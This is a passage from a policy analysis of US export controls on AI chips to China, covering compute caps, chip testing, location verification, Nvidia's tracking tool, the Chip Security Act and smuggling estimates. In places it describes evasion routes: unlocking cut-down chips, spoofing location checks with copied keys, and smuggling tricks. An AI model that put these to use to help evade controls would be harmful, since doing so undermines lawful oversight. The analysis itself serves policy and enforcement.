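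The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones. According to Holland & Knight, sites are linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate as one pooled resource, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates how much hardware it takes to exceed 12 million. The last three rows below apply the same calculation to chips scored earlier.

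| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Over the 3A090 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Yes |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 2,527 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | No |

This is a small cluster by current standards. xAI used around 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, about 130 times the limit. But a company with 758 could still train a model like Hunyuan-Large in about three months, based on the estimate above, or DeepSeek's V3 in about five, based on DeepSeek's reported chip-hours.

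BIS had planned to limit totals before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, the equivalent of nearly 50,000 H100s, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. It would also have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it. The new limit is less than half the old customer allowance. It applies to access rather than shipments, so a data centre operator can cross it by renting existing chips to a new customer, and would then need a licence.

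The published summaries don't make clear whether the count applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials write of access "to or for an entity", and Katten advises operators to track the compute given to each customer group. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a count of the access that covered "companies", in the plural, receive. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s at one site, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 79 million. An operator with such customers should ask BIS before assuming that each customer is counted separately.

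The other is the exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users. Chips that a Chinese company uses only for this don't need a licence under the new control if the supplier files a report. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this, since it says that data centres serving such systems need a licence after 90 days. If the exception holds, it could matter a great deal, because the same chip can be switched from ranking videos to training a language model.

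Data centres under the 12 million limit may still need a licence. BIS says a 2023 control already requires one when a covered company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the data centre's size. So the 12 million limit adds most for large data centres where Chinese companies are minority customers. National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect applying the 2023 control retroactively. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for all of the new rule, because BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and Congress has not passed the bill that would change this.

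The limit also shows why BIS preferred to count single chips. A supplier can find a chip's score on a data sheet, but it needs to know its customer's customers to work out the total. BIS therefore expects the supplier to collect the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

### Whether chips below the line count

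The new limit doesn't appear to cover clusters of H20s and gaming cards, where the substitution problem began. The licence requirement applies to items in 3A090 and 4A090 and a few related entries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS left the technical limits in those entries unchanged. A supplier that ships only chips below those limits therefore needs no licence under the rule, however many it ships. A data centre with 1,790 RTX 5090s would exceed the new limit, but the limit wouldn't apply to one with 20,000 RTX 5090 Ds, which together can do as much arithmetic as 6,000 H100s.

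A data centre with both kinds of chip is harder to judge. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum of all "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group, which suggests that weaker chips don't count. National Law Review describes it as the sum across all the chips in a group, which could include them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s at one site. The H100s total 11.1 million TPP and the H20s 2.4 million, so the site is below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second. WilmerHale's reading fits better with the list of covered items, but an operator this close to the limit should go by the definition in the rule.

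Leaving out the weaker chips is consistent, because a Chinese company can lawfully buy RTX 5090 Ds and run them in Shanghai, and it would be odd to stop it from renting the same cards in Malaysia. But the omission fits less well with the rule's stated purpose, which is to keep covered companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. By the estimate above, 5,000 H20s could train a model like Hunyuan-Large in about three months.

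To close this gap, BIS would have to limit the number of chips sold, because the largest clusters of weak chips are in China, where it can't count the chips in data centres. The H200 policy's cap on shipments is a model for this. A similar cap on cards like the RTX Pro 5500 would limit the total without restricting individual sales, though for now Nvidia's production capacity already does so.

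## Verifying the limit before and after sale

Anyone calculating a chip's performance score or a cluster's total starts from the manufacturer's own figures. Since January 2026, BIS has required an independent laboratory to check those figures for one group of chips, the H200 and similar processors that companies want to sell to China. Checking is harder after the sale because the buyer may not want the chip checked.

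### The laboratory test for H200-class chips

Under the BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter can ask for case-by-case review of a chip below the ceilings on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth, but a laboratory has to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and not be controlled by any company from Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. It may not have a stake in any party to the deal or earn anything from the export except its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who relied on it lose case-by-case review until they name another.

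The policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing before sending them to China. BIS would still presume denial for a shipment that went directly from Taiwan to China.

The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and in-package memory capacity are each "at or below" the figure in the licence application. The exporter also has to declare the chip's peak power use, which the laboratory does not have to confirm, and explain any change in the model's specifications since its launch. A company that launched a chip with a TPP of 23,000 and later rated it at 20,000 would have to tell BIS why, but it would not have to show that the change was permanent.

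TPP is hard to measure because the rules define it as a theoretical maximum, while a laboratory can only time real programs, which run slower. The H20 cluster described earlier reached 89% of its rated peak. If a laboratory's test program also reached 89%, a chip whose true peak was 10% above the declared figure would measure at 98% of that figure and pass.

This error hardly matters for the H200, which would have to be 33% faster than declared to reach the limit of 21,000. It matters more for AMD's MI325X, which is within 0.5% of the limit. The laboratory could remove most of the error by running the same program on an MI325X bought on the open market and comparing the results.

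### What a sample can miss

The laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch, and it chooses the sample itself. BIS set no sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large shipment are faster than declared, a laboratory that tests 60 chips at random has a 55% chance of missing all the fast ones (0.99 to the power of 60). With 300 chips, the chance falls to 5%. To be 95% sure of finding at least one fast chip, a laboratory has to test a number of chips equal to about 3 divided by the share that are fast. If one chip in a thousand is fast, that means testing about 3,000 chips.

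An exporter could gain little by exploiting this. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies have each received roughly 10,000 H200s. Hiding 100 B300s in a shipment of that size would add 5.4 million TPP to the 158 million that BIS had approved, or about 3%. The B300 also looks different from the H200, so a technician might notice it without testing it.

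The more practical gap is that the rule does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the boxes. The certificate shows that a batch passed, but BIS has to trust that the same batch was shipped. Recording serial numbers would cost almost nothing.

Testing more chips does not help detect a weakness that every chip shares. If the laboratory's test misses a firmware flaw that would let owners raise a chip's speed, it will miss the flaw whether it tests one chip or 10,000.

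### Delivered speed and recoverable speed

A speed test measures a chip's performance only as configured on the day, so it doesn't show what the chip could do if an owner removed its limits. The next table compares each chip's score as sold with the score its whole die would get at the same clock speed if every unit worked. It uses commonly quoted unit counts, and for the H20 it also assumes the H100's clock speed and unrestricted tensor cores.

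| Chip | TPP as sold | TPP of the whole die | Possible gain | Laboratory test before export to China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | 20,900 | 22,000 | 5% | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 17,270 | 9% | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 5,950 | 26% | No |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 7,570 | 59% | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 17,260 | 629% | Depends on its licence terms |

The required test mostly covers the chips with the least performance to recover. An H200 with all 144 of its streaming multiprocessors working and a clock 20% faster would score about 20,700, still under the ceiling. The gaming cards have more performance to recover, but they don't need a licence, so no independent test is required.

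BIS could close this gap by testing whether a chip's limits can be reversed. The maker would declare the scores of both the whole die and the product. For each limit that lowers the product's score, it would state where the chip stores the setting, which circuit enforces it and who can change it, including the maker itself. A laboratory would then open a few chips to check the declaration. Using the maker's design documents and a fixed budget, it would also try to run the chips faster than their rated speed. It would report the share of the lost performance it recovered and the cost per chip.

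BIS would need a legal basis for requiring the test, since it can't attach conditions to a licence that nobody has to apply for. It could treat a chip as controlled if its whole die scores above a threshold, unless the chip has passed the test. The RTX 5090 D would then have to pass the test to stay outside ECCN 3A090, but a television chip would not.

The cost would be tolerable for popular products. A $5 million test would be less than 0.1% of what Nvidia can expect to earn from the RTX Pro 5500 in China by the end of 2027. A small designer selling a few thousand chips would find it much harder to pay, and BIS might have to fund some tests itself.

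A failed attempt to remove the limit would be weaker evidence than a successful one. Miners took about three months to recover much of the speed that Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter had removed and a year to recover all of it, so a three-month test might have found the partial unlock and missed the full one. BIS would also have to keep the laboratory's findings secret, because smugglers could use a report on how to restore a chip. Even so, the test would distinguish a limit that can be removed in a week from one that a skilled team can't remove in months, which the current score does not.

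### BIS's request for locked clusters

BIS has also considered limits built into a chip that would still apply after the sale. In the October 2023 rule it asked the public for technical ways to prevent powerful chips from being used in large clusters, so that it could exempt those chips from the controls. Its example was a set of up to 256 accelerators that could not communicate outside the set faster than 1 gigabyte per second, with the cryptographic keys in tamper-proof silicon.

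Each chip in such a set would have its own secret key, and somebody the maker trusts would give it a signed list of the other members. When two chips connected, each would challenge the other to prove that it held a key on the list. Members would exchange data with each other at full speed and with anything else very slowly. The keys have to be hard to extract because an owner who could copy one into another chip could enlarge the set. The limit also has to cover the connection to the host computer, or data could leave through it. When a chip failed, the owner would need the maker's help to admit a replacement.

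A buyer of 256 H100s would have about 4 million TPP, enough to train a model like Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in roughly nine months, based on the earlier estimate. With 256 B300s, the buyer would have almost 14 million, more than the 12 million that now triggers a licence requirement for rented computing power. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power with each new generation.

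Whether the cap on outside traffic would stop people from joining sets depends on details that BIS would have had to settle, such as whether it applies to each chip or to the whole set. Suppose several sets train a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and exchange their results after every 10-second step. Each set then has to send 140 gigabytes. If the whole set shares 1 gigabyte per second, that takes 140 seconds and each step takes 150 seconds instead of 10, which is too slow to be practical. If every chip gets 1 gigabyte per second, a set of 256 chips can send the data in about half a second.

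Software has also weakened the case for such a cap. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a training method that lets separate clusters exchange results about 500 times less often. If clusters exchange results once every 500 steps, even the stricter cap would add 140 seconds to every 5,000 seconds of work, or less than 3%. Published tests of such methods have mostly used far smaller models than the ones BIS worries about, so the cap might still hinder a very large training run. It would not have limited the use of finished models, since sets can serve different users without exchanging data.

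Two think tanks published detailed designs soon after the request. Researchers at RAND analysed the fixed set and a licence that a chip would need in order to keep running. A January report from CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence.

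BIS does not appear to have adopted any such exemption. It has since tried to limit totals through quotas, the foundry presumption and the rule on remote access, which all depend on companies' records instead of on hardware. No data-centre chip on sale is known to lock itself into a set of chips. The May 2025 paper *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, still listed possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism it covered.

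### Licences that run out

An operating licence is a signed message that allows one particular chip to run until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The chip checks the signature, as it does for firmware, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. If the licence limits operations instead of time, the chip doesn't need a clock that the owner can't reset. A month at the H100's full 16-bit speed is about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, so a licence for that many would last at least a month.

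If licences last 30 days and the issuer stops renewing a chip's licence once the chip goes missing, a chip diverted on a random day will run for another 15 days on average. A smuggler would get less than 1% of a five-year working life. An expiring licence could also enforce a lower speed, which would make it the only mechanism described here that could stop an owner from using restored performance.

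Makers of consumer devices have used similar locks for years. CNAS, in a later report (December 2024), gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware stops owners from installing unauthorised apps. Apple has kept this lock working on a huge number of phones in owners' hands, though hobbyists repeatedly broke the early versions. But a data-centre chip would need a tamper-resistant counter, and the H100's counters were built for debugging. Licensing would have to wait for new chips and would not affect those already sold.

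### Finding out where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to use. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with its identity key, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip.

Suppose a server in southern Malaysia gets an answer from a chip after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away and would need a round trip of at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make the signal travel faster. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s,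 and quotes one advocate, Grunewald, as saying officials can "rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres but enough to tell Malaysia from China. The article also gives two stronger objections. The check can't show who is using the chip over the internet, and a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. For example, if somebody could copy a chip's identity key, a computer in Malaysia could respond to the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

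*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that software-only location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than the price of 40 H100s at $25,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

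*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares the timing method with inspections and video walkthroughs. Avellar thinks exporters, auditors or BIS could put all three in place within about a year. Inspectors on site are hard to fool but expensive. Video is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or generate it with AI. Timing can check a running chip almost continuously, but officials learn little from it about a chip sitting in a warehouse or shipping container. Avellar suggests using timing to flag possible problems, then following up with video or an inspection.

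Chips can also monitor one another. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, one engineer describes systems that regularly check that their neighbours are still present. Some customers would prefer this check because it doesn't reveal where the systems are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together, which the check would not detect.

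None of these methods shows whether anyone has raised a chip's speed. An RTX 5090 D in Shanghai is where Nvidia sold it, whether or not its speed has been restored. To check its limit, an official would need a signed report of its configuration, including its firmware version and which units are enabled. The newest chips can produce a similar report, but their owners would have to agree to send it.

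### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. At first, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would be used against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) stressed that the service had no kill switch.

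On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

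The tool is an open-source program on the customer's server that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but supports cryptographic attestation (signed proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact) only on the newer two. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so the tool doesn't support attestation for the most powerful Nvidia processor that BIS licenses for China. This may be Nvidia's choice more than a hardware limit, since the H100, also a Hopper chip, has an identity key and took part in the timing demonstrations.

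Because the program runs on the customer's own machine, a dishonest customer can switch it off. The requirement works only if somebody treats missing reports as suspicious, and Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply or what will happen to those that refuse. Nvidia has leverage because neoclouds need to buy its next generation of chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said his firm would adopt the tool if doing so helped its Malaysian customers get approved. Honest customers may therefore accept tracking readily, which would leave officials with fewer sites to worry about.

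### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters use a "chip security mechanism" on controlled AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

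The committee's version of the Chip Security Act is looser than its name suggests. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Timing checks and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and the department would choose. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange the room beforehand, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice.

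The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently said otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds 17 days later makes his account easier to believe.

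*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

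As introduced, the Chip Security Act covered chips in ECCN 3A090 and 4A090 and some related entries. It would require a security mechanism on an H200 in Malaysia but not on a cut-down gaming card that needs no licence. The bill addresses diversion but does nothing to stop owners from restoring the performance of cut-down chips.

### Kill switches and China's reaction

Nvidia has publicly said since August 2025, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argues that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness, because hackers or a hostile government could find it and shut down hospitals, banks or power companies that use the hardware. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they agree. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as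 a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

So the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not stop it. Foster plans to introduce a further bill in 2027 that would require operating licences for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. CNAS proposed something similar in 2024, and Nvidia's objection applies fully to Foster's plan. A flaw in the licensing system, or the loss of its signing key, could stop a great many chips at once. A licence that slowed chips instead of stopping them would do less harm, but power grid operators would not want their chips slowed either.

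China reacted before any of this became law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no evidence, and it had a commercial motive for suspicion because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China made exceptions to its restrictions on American chips in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

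A lock that reports to Nvidia or to Washington would give Beijing a better argument against the chips than it had in 2025. A limit that needs the owner's cooperation after the sale is therefore probably unworkable for chips sold lawfully in China, and officials should count only on limits that hold without it. Tracking is more likely to work in Malaysia or the Gulf, where buyers want more shipments and governments have no rival chips to promote.

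### An owner with time and tools

The main technical objection to all these mechanisms is that the chip's owner has physical possession of it, so the owner's engineers can study it in their own laboratory for years. Hobbyists have broken the protections on game consoles and pay-television cards many times, and some Chinese laboratories have far more money than those hobbyists.

Avellar makes the usual reply, that a breakable mechanism is still worth having if it makes evasion more expensive. A buyer who needs 10,000 chips has to pay the extra cost 10,000 times. Whether this works depends on the price of the chip. Suppose that removing a lock takes $25,000 of skilled work per chip. That would triple the cost of a $12,000 H20 and make the effort pointless, but it would add only 7% to the roughly $350,000 per chip that Chinese buyers seem to have paid for B300s.

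The reply also assumes that the owner has to attack each chip separately. That is true of physical attacks on the silicon, but a firmware flaw, like the fuse flaws discussed earlier, would cost almost nothing to exploit on each extra chip. A designer who relies on cost to deter attacks has to make sure that the cheapest attack is a physical one, which is another reason to put limits in circuits and give each chip its own key.

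Location checks have an advantage over speed limits because an owner hiding a diverted chip must keep producing convincing responses to timing checks for as long as the chip runs. If the responses stop, officials have the chip's serial number and last known address. An owner has to defeat a speed limit only once, and outsiders may never know.

They also need people to follow up. If 1% of the chips in a fleet of 100,000 stopped reporting each month because of ordinary faults and maintenance, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a month. Avellar describes the agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and doubts that the administration's $450 million budget request for 2027 would fully close the gap. She suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

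## Deciding where enforcement effort should go

BIS cannot pursue every workaround, and it can only penalise the ones that break a rule. These include lying to a foundry about a chip, but not selling a chip just below the control threshold. The regulations largely do not cover restoring a chip's performance after the sale, or supplying the means to do it.

### A chip just below the line

A maker that describes its chip truthfully and stays under the limits of ECCN 3A090 has broken no rule, so BIS has no violation to prove. BIS can still stop the sales by changing the threshold or, as with the H20, by sending the maker a letter.

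BIS has a better tool for chips in the milder tier, 3A090.b. An exporter using the main licence exception for China has to notify BIS, which has 25 days to object. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that officials also consider the quantity, the buyer and the use, so a chip that meets the technical conditions can still need a licence. The H20 was not subject to this review because it was outside both tiers. BIS could ask for the same notice for any chip within, say, 10% of a limit. That would have covered the H20, the L20 and both of Nvidia's gaming cards for China without reclassifying any of them.

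The 2022 rule also created a control that depends on a chip's use. A supplier needs a licence for many ordinary chips and computers if it knows that they will go into a "supercomputer" in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines this as a system that can do 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. At their rated speeds, about 4,550 H20s or 1,900 RTX 5090 Ds would be fast enough.

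So supplying lawful chips for a large cluster can be unlawful, but BIS would have to prove that the supplier knew about the cluster. One commenter warned that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and quietly add machines later. BIS replied that it expects suppliers to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but doesn't expect them to get a statement from every computer user in China. A company would have trouble claiming ignorance if it sold 5,000 H20s to a single site, but not if it sold them through distributors.

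### A false statement to a foundry

When a designer understates a chip's speed to a foundry, the foundry may ship a controlled die without a licence. Section 764.2 of the regulations prohibits misrepresentation in connection with an export, evasion, and acting with knowledge of a violation. In a civil case against the foundry, BIS has to prove only that the die exceeded the limits and that nobody had a licence. A criminal case also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

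BIS can easily enforce its rules against a foundry such as TSMC, which depends on American equipment and customers. A Chinese designer is much harder to punish, and BIS usually responds by adding the company to the Entity List, as it did with Sophgo. The November 2026 rule makes a Chinese designer's honesty matter less, because BIS now has to show who owns the company, which is usually easier than showing how fast its chip runs.

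### A buyer who raises the clock

An engineer in Shanghai who raises the clock of an H20 in their employer's data centre does not export, re-export or transfer it, so the controls don't apply. The company bought the chip lawfully, and if the sale needed no licence, it has no licence conditions to breach.

BIS might have a case if the chip changes hands. In 2023 it told a commenter that sending an item to another company for repair, storage or even destruction counts as a transfer. A buyer who needed no licence to buy the item can generally send it out for repair without one. But a workshop that restores the chip and returns it is arguably transferring a 3A090 item within China, which requires a licence. The same argument would apply to anyone who resold the chip.

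BIS doesn't appear to have brought such a case, and the workshop would have a good defence. Under the entry, classifiers must assume that the manufacturer's highest claimed speed is the maximum, and Nvidia's claim would not have changed. BIS would have to show that a demonstrated higher speed overrides the claim. Even then, the defendant would be a Chinese company, and the evidence would be in a machine that no American official can inspect.

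This gap also protects suppliers. In its 2023 remarks, BIS warned that a reseller could be liable for selling a supercomputer while knowing of a violation. But if restoring a chip is not itself a violation, a supplier who knows that a customer is doing it and keeps selling to them may not be liable.

BIS could close the gap with a rule modelled on the remote access rule. National Law Review explains that a foreign data centre that begins serving restricted customers can need authorisation for controlled chips it already has, and that exporters must warn buyers about this. BIS could likewise require a licence to raise a chip's TPP over a threshold after the sale, and make sellers tell their customers. The rule would rarely catch anyone in China, but a company that BIS can reach would break it by continuing to supply a customer known to be raising chips' TPP without a licence. WilmerHale's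 doubts about whether BIS may regulate a computing service would probably matter less here, since the control would apply to a physical chip.

### Software and keys that unlock a chip

In December 2024 BIS clarified that a software key that gives access to hardware is controlled like the hardware, or under the matching software entry. Sending a customer a key to keep running an H100 can therefore require the same permission as sending the H100.

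However, a note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024) excludes keys that "unlock dormant functionality in an item". A key that restored the H20's missing tensor speed would closely fit that description. The note adds that new features may change the item's classification, but by then the chip would already be in China and its owner would not be exporting it.

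The exclusion is sensible for most products. Companies often sell network equipment or measuring instruments with some features switched off and later charge for a key to unlock them, and few of those keys matter for national security. BIS could keep the exclusion for those keys and end it for any key that takes a chip over the 3A090 limits.

Until then, BIS's best argument rests on a different entry, ECCN 4E001, which controls technology "required" for a computer to reach the 3A090 limits. In 2023 BIS wrote that a step as simple as inserting a card into a slot could count as "development" or "production" of a controlled computer. If so, instructions for lifting the performance caps on a server full of H20s should be controlled too. A defendant would reply that running a computer faster is "use", and that in the same rule BIS excluded technology for the use of these computers. BIS promised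 further guidance, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

BIS can enforce its rules against Nvidia and against any American engineer who sends an unlocking tool to a Chinese customer. Nvidia would risk far more than it could gain by supplying a key. BIS probably can't enforce its rules against a foreign programmer who relies on no American technology. The regulations also generally don't cover software published for anyone to download, so a free tool like those the cryptocurrency miners used might not break any export rule.

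BIS could add an entry for chips that borrows the wording of ECCN 3D202, the entry on software that unlocks frequency changers. This would settle the dispute about "use", but it would not cover published software.

### Counting the routes in H100s

The table compares the main ways Chinese companies have obtained computing power. One H100 equivalent is the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, so the figures understate how well chips like the H20 generate text.

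| Route | H100 equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Mostly before April 2025 |
| Dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained | 607,000–880,000 | Up to 2024 |
| Smuggling | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Renting abroad | Roughly 400,000–500,000 | Around 2025 |
| Approved H200s and MI325Xs | 880,000–1.16 million, mostly undelivered | December 2025 to May 2026 |
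| Huawei's 910B output | About 80,000 | 2024 |
| Data-centre chips restored after sale | None known | |

The first row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts about 1.5 million H20s, equal to 224,000 H100s. The rental figure is a rough calculation. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about a third of China's total, so the total is about 2 million, and ChinaTalk put the rented share at about a fifth. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an S&P Global report that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. The rows overlap because a chip that investigators count as missing may be in a rented data centre.

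Chinese production is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from lawful imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 460,000 for lawful imports leaves about 740,000 for Chinese production, which is within the range for the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. The match could be a coincidence, since the estimates come from two organisations, but it suggests that much of what counts as Chinese production began as dies made in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts Huawei's reported 910B output in 2024 at 200,000 chips.

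The licensing figures need the most care because approved chips may not have shipped. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), these were H200s and MI325Xs, and a Commerce official told the committee in July that very few had shipped. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the records still listed orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as "not shipped".

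Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October would be about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia has not yet counted most of them as sales. Either way, Chinese buyers had received far fewer chips than BIS had approved.

The table includes no known case of owners restoring a chip's performance, but the potential gain is large. If Chinese owners raised the clocks of all 1.5 million H20s by 20%, they would gain about 45,000 H100 equivalents. If they removed only the tensor limit, each chip would go from 15% to an estimated 59% of an H100, and the total gain would be about 660,000 H100 equivalents, as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Restoring every chip fully would add about 1.27 million. Preventing restoration takes one good design review before the chip goes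 on sale, so the review is worth doing even if a flaw is unlikely.

### Smuggling cases and what gives them away

Epoch AI used two methods for its estimate. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated sales by dealers inside China. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. Much of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from that assumption, and there is little evidence to narrow the range.

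Other data support this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest criminal case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

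That largest case involves about $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that employees sold them through a front company that sent most of them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes the buyer as a Bangkok company and reports that the conspirators used a hair dryer to move stickers from real servers to dummies. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed the buyer lacked data centre space for so many machines. Epoch AI estimates the order at about 80,000 chips, which would need at least 100 megawatts if they drew as much power as chips in an H100 server. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a reason for suspicion.

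Nvidia's point is fair for a single order, since companies do buy servers before they finish a building. But an exporter could ask for the customer's power contract before shipping $2.5 billion of hardware, and a genuine customer would have one.

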